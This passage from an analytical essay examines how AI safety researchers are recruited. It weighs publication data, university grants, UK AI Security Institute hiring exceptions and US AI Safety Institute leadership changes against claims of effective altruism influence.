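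However, the shortage of such papers may mean that people who study these subjects publish elsewhere. It also doesn't show that community research shrank. The number of papers on agent foundations, a theoretical topic long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent because the total number of safety papers grew much faster.

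*Whose Safety?* also reports that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at the study's seven machine learning and language processing conferences, and the rest at its three conferences on ethics and society. The first group supplied 97.5 per cent of all the papers in the study, so safety papers were about as likely as any others to appear there. The figure is therefore weak evidence that safety has joined the academic mainstream.

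The 97.1 per cent figure is some evidence of the authors' professional setting. They publish where other machine learning researchers do and have to satisfy the same reviewers, while about a third of ethics papers appear at the three specialist conferences. But the figure can't show how anyone was recruited. Interpretability, the largest topic, is also the field of Neel Nanda, who came through EA, and a paper of his would be counted the same way as one by a professor who has never heard of EA.

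Even if most of the new authors are outsiders, they may not be direct hires. If a language researcher starts studying how people trick chatbots while keeping her existing job, no employer has recruited her into safety work. Academic growth can therefore reduce the share of people recruited through the community without any direct hiring. The researcher's new doctoral students are closer to direct hires, at least if they apply to her department in the usual way and take up safety because she works on it.

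### Countries and institutions

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a model to find safety articles across the academic literature, using what its *Still a drop in the bucket* calls a "very broad definition". The model found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, though ETO warns that some are false positives. Annual output rose 312 per cent over the period, but safety was still only about 2 per cent of AI research.

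ETO's later figures cover 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

The American articles are 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. That is roughly 25 times as many as Silva and Oduro found over a similar period.

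Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles of any institution, with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley each published between 400 and 460. The ten most productive companies include Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, although 77 articles would have been enough to make the list. Both publish a lot of research on their own websites, but their absence from a list that includes Bosch makes it clear that the ranking covers a different field from the one Jan Leike was hiring for.

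Effective altruism's student groups and career advisers are unlikely to account for much of this output, or for a fifteenfold increase in India, even though the movement has followers in many countries. The ETO figures are therefore good evidence that most safety research in the broad sense comes from outside the community, but poor evidence of a change. A large literature of this kind already existed in 2018, so on this definition the share of researchers recruited through the community was low long before the hiring that is supposed to have reduced it.

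We also can't read the falling American share across ETO's editions as a trend, because ETO probably changed its data or its classifier. American authors appear on 40 per cent of the articles in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, on 30 per cent in the next edition and on 21 per cent in the latest figures. The last two periods share five of their six years and American output was growing, yet the number of American articles falls from about 13,500 (30 per cent of 45,000) to 11,829.

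### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship could in principle show whether newcomers work apart from the AI safety community. Roytburg and Miller used it instead to study the division between safety and ethics. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which reduced the sample from 20,690 authors to 4,564.

In the study, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. If people had chosen collaborators without regard to field, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent. The clustering is real but may be less extreme than these figures suggest. The three percentages are exactly consistent with every author belonging to one of two groups, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The calculation seems either to have omitted them or to have assigned each of them to one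 field. Omitting them would make the two fields look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two fields. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0 per cent of these chains. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals.

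However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1 per cent still accounted for 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some people have a great many co-authors and would link almost any two groups. They also found that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels. This result is also weaker than it first seems, because the figure for pairs of ethics authors was 15.0 per cent, so ethics researchers were even less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers.

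Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar separation in the content of papers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, and only 59 of more than 3,500 as serious attempts to connect the two fields.

These results suggest that AI ethics has not been a large source of safety researchers. If many ethics specialists had moved into safety, we would expect them to have brought more of their old collaborators and concerns. Researchers who entered safety from outside the field more probably came from other parts of computer science.

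The results don't show how separate those outsiders are from the community. "Safety" in this network includes community veterans, robustness researchers and anyone else who used the relevant terms, so a high rate of collaboration within safety could mean that they all work together or that they form several groups that work separately. The network also excludes 16,126 authors with only one paper. Most newcomers will be among them, including people we want to know about, such as a student who published her first safety paper in 2025.

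A better test would combine co-authorship data with public profiles to check whether each newcomer wrote their first safety paper with someone who already had ties to the community. If most did, the community was probably still bringing people in, even through university laboratories, but if few did, academic growth was probably independent of it.

### Three university groups

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is the best-known academic safety group. Stuart Russell, who founded it in 2016, was already a prominent computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook when he turned to safety, and he did not come from a student EA group. The centre still took money from Open Philanthropy and attracted recruits from the community, such as Rohin Shah. It is a small part of the university, and its 10 to 18 technical safety staff are unlikely to have written most of Berkeley's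 412 articles in ETO's count.

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania are further from the AI safety community. Both work on control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as robots and aircraft within safe limits. Penn's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, reported that they won one of the first 11 awards from a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on safe machine learning. Control engineers spent decades proving that machines would stay within safe limits before anyone called this AI safety. Most students in such a laboratory probably come through ordinary engineering admissions.

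Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, is harder to classify. In September 2025 the university's data institute, TDAI (2025), announced that she had won two grants from Open Philanthropy, the first at Ohio State from the funder's call for technical safety research. One funds work on AI agents that operate a computer for a user and can act against the user's intentions even when nothing in the input is malicious.

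If Sun took up the subject because of the call, a community funder brought her into it, although she may never have met an effective altruist. If she was already working on the risks of such agents, the grant only paid for research she had chosen herself. A student who joins her group on this money has even less connection to that community, since he might know only that his professor had a funded project.

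Nobody appears to have collected data on how students at any of the three universities entered AI safety. This is a large gap, because many academic researchers are students, and many of these students later join labs and government institutes.

### Grants as a tie to the community

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the clearest case of community-linked money inside ordinary academic science. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners and carried their logos. The call set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first year.

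Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, equal to 46 per cent of the first year's awards, or a quarter of the roughly $20 million that Ahmed mentioned on Overthink. Since NSF put the money into a common programme, we can't say which professors or students it paid for. A researcher who classified people by funding would have to count either everyone on the 11 projects or no one as tied to the community.

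One view is that grants like this extend the community's influence. Open Philanthropy listed this one under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it evidently expected the programme to serve its own goals. Professors write proposals to fit open calls, and their students learn the subject and may make careers in it. A funder can shift a field this way without persuading anyone that AI threatens humanity. The partnership also gives the cause some of NSF's authority. Open Philanthropy has supported other mainstream bodies too, including a recommended $309,441 to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for work on machine learning in settings where failures are dangerous.

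The other view is that the grants draw in researchers who never join the community. NSF asked for systems that remain reliable in extreme events and for ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. An engineer can work on these problems without any opinion about superintelligence. According to ExecutiveGov, the winning projects include new methods in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Another project funded under the partnership, which GrantEngine lists as running until July 2027, tests its methods on small self-driving cars. NSF also judged the proposals by its usual criteria of scientific merit and wider benefit.

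Both views can be true, because a funder can influence what people study without changing which professional communities they belong to. On recruitment, the topics favour the second view, because they look like a continuation of what control and robotics researchers already did. *Whose Safety?* would probably class much of the work as reliability.

But if these researchers would have done the same work anyway, the grants didn't draw them into AI safety either, and only relabelled and funded existing research. As with training programmes, comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to settle this.

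The first round was too small to change the field's make-up much, even on generous assumptions. Suppose each of the 11 projects supported three full-time doctoral students and two professors who gave it a fifth of their time, and that all of them were new to safety and had no community ties. They would add about 37 FTEs. In a field of 1,100, that would reduce the community-recruited share from 60 per cent to 58 per cent.

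Academics can now also get money for this work from funders that did not come out of the community. Gyevnár had support from UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, and Kasirzadeh had support from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The UK AI Security Institute also makes grants through its Alignment Project. As the number of such funders grows, fewer academics will need community-linked money to work on safety.

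The new funders aren't always separate from the old ones, though. The grants website Granted AI lists a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy among the advisers to Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. If that is right, a professor with a Schmidt grant would have no financial tie to the community, even though someone from the community's largest funder had advised the programme that paid her.

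## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest government employer in McAleese's headcount. It was founded in 2023, so it recruited all its staff in the years when direct hiring is supposed to have changed the field. Civil service law requires it to account for how it fills posts, so outsiders know more about its hiring procedures than about any lab's. They know much less about what its staff did before joining than about how it hired them.

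### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

In its first 11 weeks, according to AISI, the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board drawn from machine learning and national security. By the end of October 2023 it had also hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It hired 23 researchers from then until February 2024, and had more than 30 by May.

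AISI was several times larger by 2026. Its *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, and *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement from that spring, put the whole organisation at around 250. AISI doesn't publish a separate total for policy and operations, but the difference suggests a little under 150 people. They include recruiters, finance staff and a strategy team of nine, whose members come from the civil service, technology companies and consulting, according to AISI's *Strategy Lead* advertisement.

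McAleese estimated that AISI had 75 FTEs in September 2025, including non-technical staff. AISI's own figures are higher, partly because they are at least six months later and AISI was growing quickly, and partly because someone who runs the payroll or finds office space may not count as working on AI safety. But McAleese's total is also well below AISI's figure for technical staff alone, so he probably missed some people. He relied on team pages and LinkedIn, where civil servants, especially those from intelligence work, tend to be hard to find.

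The correction affects estimates for the whole field. If 80 per cent of people outside government were community-recruited and nobody inside it was, McAleese's figures would give an overall share of 70 per cent. Replacing his 75 with 250 would lower that to 60 per cent, and replacing it with 100 would lower it to 68 per cent. Whether AISI's support staff are counted could therefore change the result by eight points, without any new information about how anyone was recruited.

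### Hiring without an open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires civil servants to be hired on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, or when the government is taking part in an employment scheme. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, decides what qualifies. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) lists ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments and secondments. Exceptions accounted for 6,977 of the 98,328 new civil servants in 2023–24, or 7 per cent.

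Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, for up to two years, but they need the Commission's prior approval if the post carries a director's rank or salary. Some AISI engineers are paid that much, though few hold the rank. A July 2026 AISI advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, offered up to £145,000, nearly half of it as a "technical allowance" on top of ordinary civil service pay. Without some other arrangement, the Commission would have had to consider each such appointment individually.

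In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI wanted people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying, and it argued that their skills weren't available elsewhere in government. The two bodies piloted "class approvals", in which the Commission approves a type of appointment before anyone has been chosen, and the department can then make several such appointments without asking again.

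AISI had to meet conditions on the type of role and how it selected people, which included technical and behavioural interviews. It must also regularly report each appointee's details to the Commission, which every six months publishes the names of those at or above the director's pay band. The Commission was satisfied enough with the pilot to let AISI make more appointments this way, and has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

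The process can still be fairly long for a technical applicant. AISI's *Careers* page lists a CV and short statement, one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders.

An appointment by exception can also follow a public advertisement. AISI was advertising research posts on Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site, in January 2024, as WiredGov reported. That August, DSIT's *UX Engineer* advertisement labelled a job at AISI "Temporary (not fair and open)". (DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, housed AISI until the government scrapped the department in 2026.) A stranger could have got the job by answering that advertisement, and the appointment would still have counted as an exception under the Commission's rules.

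### Strangers and acquaintances

Fast hiring can recruit people, such as machine learning engineers with other job offers, who won't wait months for an ordinary civil service competition. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer at the time, said the new process let it compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent". She and the Commission were both describing their own achievement, but AISI would plausibly have hired fewer engineers from industry without the new process.

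The same freedom makes it easier to appoint people AISI's managers already know. The Commission's account of the conditions mentions interviews but not advertising. A manager who has to fill a post quickly will probably think first of former colleagues and people she has met at workshops, and in a field this small many of them will have come through EA or rationalist groups. Interviews would test whether they were good enough, but a better candidate who never heard about the job wouldn't be interviewed.

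In its 2024 review of exceptions across government, the Commission found a few cases in which departments had not properly explained why they chose a particular person. It advised departments to make the search as open as possible even when they couldn't hold a full competition. The review covered 70 organisations and didn't single out AISI, so it shows a risk of favouritism in the system, but not that AISI favoured its acquaintances.

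AISI looks for recruits both inside and outside the AI safety community. In 2026 it advertised for a deputy director to lead a team that seeks out people "who would not normally be available to government", such as researchers at frontier labs and engineers at start-ups. The deputy director would also oversee AISI's presence at conferences and "in the AI safety community". The lab researchers and that community may overlap, because some of the researchers may have joined their labs through a student EA group.

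### The published exceptions

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which nominally covers April to September 2025, lists 15 people at AISI, all on 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 people listed, at various departments, were on secondment, so AISI was the only body using class approvals to make temporary appointments at Pay Band 2 or above.

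Four of the 15 had software engineering jobs and three were research engineers. The rest included a chief information security officer, a data scientist and the heads of testing and alignment. Companies of every kind employ software engineers and security officers, so some of these people may well be direct hires. But the list doesn't include their previous jobs or how AISI found them. The head of alignment, Benjamin Hilton, has the same name as the 80,000 Hours author who estimated the size of the field in 2022, but it isn't clear from the list alone whether they are the same person.

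The 15 are also an unusual group, because the list covers only people paid at least as much as a director. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, DSIT said it had made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August, and that many of its recent ones were technical staff at AISI. But in its *Response* to a similar request, DSIT withheld the names of everyone below the senior civil service, including a member of AISI's technical staff, so people outside government can't look up their careers.

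The Commission has told departments they should be able to show how they identified each person they appoint by exception. If AISI keeps such records for its technical staff, it could publish how many answered an advertisement, how many came through a referral and how many its recruiters approached, without naming anyone. These figures would show how often AISI hires people it already knows, though not how its staff first became interested in AI safety.

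According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms*, a department needs the Commission's approval to extend an exception beyond two years. People who joined in spring 2025 will therefore have to leave by spring 2027 unless they get an extension or another kind of post. Because these terms are so short, AISI's mix of staff could change a good deal in a couple of years, and a survey taken in 2026 might soon be out of date.

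### The leaders

Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, is a technology investor and entrepreneur. Leung has the clearest documented tie to the older AI safety field. BusinessCloud reports that she co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. She later led governance work at OpenAI, then became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons.

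Geoffrey Irving joined the institute as research director in early 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024) and later became chief scientist. He had led a team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, so his move gave the government an experienced researcher but brought nobody new into AI safety. Chris Summerfield, a later research director, came from the University of Oxford.

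Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had the career least like those of the early AI safety community. He had worked in government since 2007 and been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He replaced Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, whom the government had promoted within DSIT.

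Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete would succeed him. De Zoete had founded a company that helped people with their household bills. Before that, he had been a ministerial adviser and the digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). He was also the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work to set up AISI, according to *Henry de Zoete*, a profile from the Oxford Martin School, where he was a visiting fellow in AI governance.

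Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, looks like a direct hire. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was a civil servant who worked on Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees before becoming the taskforce's head of safety in 2023. He later helped run AISI's research. The biography lists no community programme or organisation, though a short official biography would probably leave that out.

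The directors' varied careers are weak evidence about the backgrounds of the other 240 or so people. Governments choose directors for their standing with ministers, companies and intelligence agencies, which matters much less when AISI is hiring a research engineer. The director's job also passed from Ilott to a GCHQ official and then to a former political adviser in about a year, while most of the people doing the testing presumably stayed.

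Leaders affect recruitment through the people they know and persuade. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that people often asked about his move because they were considering a similar one, and he set out to encourage them. Someone who followed him from a lab would be new to government but might have worked on AI safety for years.

### Claims of EA influence

Ahmed reported that the 80,000 Hours job board listed UK government vacancies, which is the most direct reason to expect community recruits at AISI. But she gives no number for AISI, and people who got those jobs could have found them elsewhere.

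Staff have also moved in the other direction. Tom Reed, a new podcast host at 80,000 Hours, told listeners that he had worked at AISI on testing models before their release, and had then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His later jobs don't show how he got to AISI. He may have known people in the movement for years or met them through his government job.

AISI's priorities may also reflect the movement's influence. When the institute changed its name in 2025, DSIT explained in a letter that it would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said it was disappointed. The decision suited effective altruists, who have long argued for putting the largest possible harms first.

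Ministers had their own reasons, though. The letter cites public expectations and national security, and a government with no effective altruists in it could have made the same choice. Explaining the new name, Hogarth said that AISI had focused on security from the start and had built a team of scientists to evaluate serious risks to the public. He was not responding to an accusation about effective altruism, and the scientists could have come from that movement or from elsewhere.

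There is good evidence of contact between AISI and the community, and it would be surprising if none of AISI's researchers had come through it. It is unknown whether they make up a tenth of the technical staff or most of it. The community's share of all AISI staff would also be quite different. For example, if 60 of 100 technical staff and 15 of the other 150 staff were recruited from the community, it would have supplied most of the technical staff but only 30 per cent of AISI.

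### Security careers

AISI set up a team on criminal misuse of AI when it changed its name, and Hogarth spoke of a closer partnership with the national security community. Transformer expected Beaumont's appointment to strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies. AISI says its policy, operations and strategy staff include people from national security and the prime minister's office. But national security experts had been on its advisory board since 2023, so this recruitment began before the name change.

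AISI's July 2026 advertisement for a security engineer shows that some of the work is open to people from ordinary careers. AISI wanted someone who could write good code quickly and run cloud systems, but it didn't require a career in security. Practical knowledge of AI risks was desirable but not essential. The advertisement listed taking "the trajectory of frontier AI seriously" among the signs of a good fit, which could describe an engineer from a phone company as well as a regular reader of LessWrong. It also encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every item.

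Security clearance affects who can take these jobs. The engineer would need Security Check clearance, which AISI would sponsor but which normally requires five years of living in the UK. The deputy director's post was open only to people who already held that clearance, many of whom will have worked in government or defence. The rules for such posts favour people with that background over someone from a Berkeley non-profit, and can also keep out researchers with no connection to either group. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow and restrictive vetting can stop experts new to Britain from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but they do not all have access to the same material.

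AISI has not published how many of its staff came from intelligence or cyber security, and a study of public profiles would probably miss many of them. Transformer noted that Beaumont, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. If other AISI staff from intelligence are equally hard to find, such a study would overstate the AI safety community's share of the institute's staff.

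AISI may soon employ more people of every kind. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, compared with a budget of £66 million a year. In the announcement, the government didn't specify how much would go to salaries, computing and grants.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds research by people it doesn't employ. Its largest such scheme is the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025 with more than £15 million from several governments, companies, investors and philanthropists. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said total funding had reached £27 million.

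The fund is meant to bring new people into AI safety. Irving (2025) posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* on a forum for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He wrote that he wanted more experts in complexity theory, the theory of how models learn, and software verification to work on safety, including people who hadn't worked on it before. He invited them to apply for funding and to attend a conference in London. Most readers of the forum could have seen the announcement without knowing an effective altruist.

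In a social media post, Irving said that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications to the fund from 42 countries and found about 100 of them very promising. He didn't say how many of the applicants were new to safety. Researchers already in the safety community would also have heard about the fund, and they had more practice explaining why their work mattered for alignment, so they could have received most of the grants even if hundreds of outsiders applied.

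If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, they would average £450,000 each. If that paid for two full-time researchers per project, the projects would employ 120 people. If the field had 1,100 people before, 60 per cent of them community-recruited, adding 120 newcomers with no community ties would lower that share to 54 per cent. If half of those 120 were already in the field, the share would fall to 57 per cent. The effect would be larger than that of the first round of the National Science Foundation's programme on similar assumptions, but AISI's own staff list would not include any of these researchers.

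Like other academics who take up safety in their existing jobs, these grant holders wouldn't be direct hires. Some of the 60 groups will probably return to their old subjects when their grants end.

Part of the team that ran the fund has left the government. Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team are founding a non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematics to alignment. Their announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, gives a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In the next headcount, the founders who left AISI will move from the government row to the non-profit row, although their route into the field is the same.

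## The US institute and the European AI Office

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain's taskforce became an institute. It put the US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department that specialises in measurement and publishes standards. The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024, within its digital policy department. Both parent organisations already employed people who worked on AI, so both could fill posts with existing staff.

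An official who moves from telecoms policy to testing AI models is a direct hire, but one who was already writing AI standards in 2021 and continued at one of the new bodies has only changed job title. A staff list would show both as joining AI safety in 2024.

### The first US leaders

The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elham Tabassi, who became chief technology officer, had been at NIST for years and had led its work on a framework for managing AI risks, which the agency published in January 2023. She is an example of an official who was doing something close to AI safety before her employer used the term.

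The U.S. Department of Commerce added five more leaders to the U.S. AI Safety Institute in April 2024 (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Mara Campbell came from another part of the department and Mark Latonero from a White House AI office. Adam Russell had run an AI division at the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich was a political scientist at Stanford. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety.

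Four of these seven people came from other federal jobs and two from universities. Christiano is the only one with a well-known tie to EA. If the other six had no such tie, the institute recruited at most one of its seven leaders through the community, but it gave Christiano its most senior safety post.

### The Christiano appointment

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. At OpenAI he ran the language model alignment team and did pioneering work on RLHF, the method of training models on human ratings. He later launched a project to test frontier models from outside the companies that build them, which became part of METR. He had worked on the dangers of highly capable AI for years, so the government was hiring from inside the AI safety field, even though his CV resembles that of a computer scientist recruited from industry.

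In March 2024, before the official announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. The appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

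VentureBeat based this on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It didn't say whether they worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave, or whether anyone had done so in writing. It asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but published before hearing from them.

The only expert it named was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden had ordered. But he also understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive, since their tradition was careful measurement and the institute was supposed to evaluate hypothetical risks. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove away star scientists, though he wrote on X that hiring someone quickly was something to celebrate.

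This is thin support for the "internal crisis" that VentureBeat described. A threat to resign is fairly specific, though, and two sources could easily have heard one. Some scientists at NIST probably did object, but the article gives no indication of how many.

The department responded in its April announcement that it had chosen people "who are the best in their fields", as quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. This defended the competence of all five appointees, but the reported critics of Christiano were worried about his objectivity.

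If the report was right, some existing staff treated a tie to EA as a reason not to hire someone. Such resistance could keep community recruits out of government, or lead them to keep quiet about how they came to the field. It didn't keep Christiano out. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By then he had outlasted several directors.

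Members of the House science committee from both parties had raised a related complaint in a December 2023 letter, which criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. VentureBeat linked the letter to a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with its own ties to EA. An open competition would have given researchers outside the existing network a better chance of working with the institute, though it wouldn't have shown how the institute's staff entered the field.

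### Cuts and changes of director

President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Kelly left soon afterwards. In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, which would severely weaken the institute. As many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff were at risk, according to Fortune (2025).

The planned cuts targeted probationary staff, who are typically in their first year or two in a job and include some recently promoted people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. The institute was 15 months old, so nearly everyone it had hired from a company, a university or a non-profit would have been on probation. A long-serving NIST scientist who had transferred to the institute probably wouldn't have been. The cuts would therefore have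 removed newcomers to government, whether community recruits or direct hires, and spared existing officials with new duties. However, these reports described managers' plans and did not count who left.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

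Collin Burns, an AI safety researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within a week. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 and had earlier worked on OpenAI's Superalignment project. According to MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. According to Transformer, he served four days and was removed partly because of the administration's hostility towards the company.

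His replacement, Chris Fall, had a much more ordinary career in government science. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. Before that he ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science, and he had also held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research. Fall looks like a direct hire, but the government chose him because it wanted someone with no connection to Anthropic, not because it had widened its search for talent. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

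The centre changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. An Associated Press story in November, published as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, called the centre "tiny" and said that it had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. The centre was still publishing some material on 24 November, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI systems increase what people can do.

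### The size of the US centre

McAleese put the US centre's staff at 10 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre, but the maximum this implies for the US centre depends on the UK figure used. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the UK institute at roughly 100 employees, which would mean no more than 33 at the US centre. If Transformer was instead using the figure of about 250 from the UK institute's own job advertisement, the maximum would be about 83.

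The budget suggests the lower ceiling is closer to the truth. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. A loan of another $10 million, spread over two years, could raise that to 60. The centre most likely has a few dozen people at most, so moving three of them to the White House would noticeably change any headcount.

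Their work has also changed. In March 2026, Andrew Kane, then the centre's chief of staff, presented priorities that included encouraging the use of American AI and tracking competition with China, alongside secure deployment (slides published by NIST, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that evaluations of national security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gives the centre the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

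An analyst who tested models for dangerous capabilities in 2024 and now compares the prices of Chinese and American models may no longer work on AI safety. She is on the same payroll, her route into government has not changed, and McAleese's headcount would still include her.

Counting every AI specialist in government, on the other hand, would overstate the number working on AI safety. Lawfare reported that Biden's "AI Talent Surge" had brought in 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, which is 25 times McAleese's figure for the institute. But the surge was meant to relieve a general shortage of data scientists and software engineers across federal agencies, so most of those hires presumably did not work on AI safety.

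The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that federal hiring procedures make it difficult for the Commerce Department to recruit technical staff quickly and keep them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", temporary spells in government.

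Britain addressed the same problem with class approvals, which speed up temporary appointments. A comparable American scheme would need money as well as faster procedures. A bill before Congress would raise the centre's funding to only $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it should be closer to $100 million.

NIST said on the centre's careers page in late 2026 that the Frontier Assessment team wasn't hiring. That team builds the infrastructure for large evaluations and briefs officials on the state of AI, so it is one of the likelier places for a machine learning engineer from an ordinary company to enter the field.

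### Guest researchers and fellows

Some people who work at federal agencies are not civil servants. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists several ways to take part, including guest researcher arrangements and federal jobs. US law also lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to agencies, and the home employer may keep paying some or all of their salary. A professor on loan could be counted as a government employee, an academic, both or neither.

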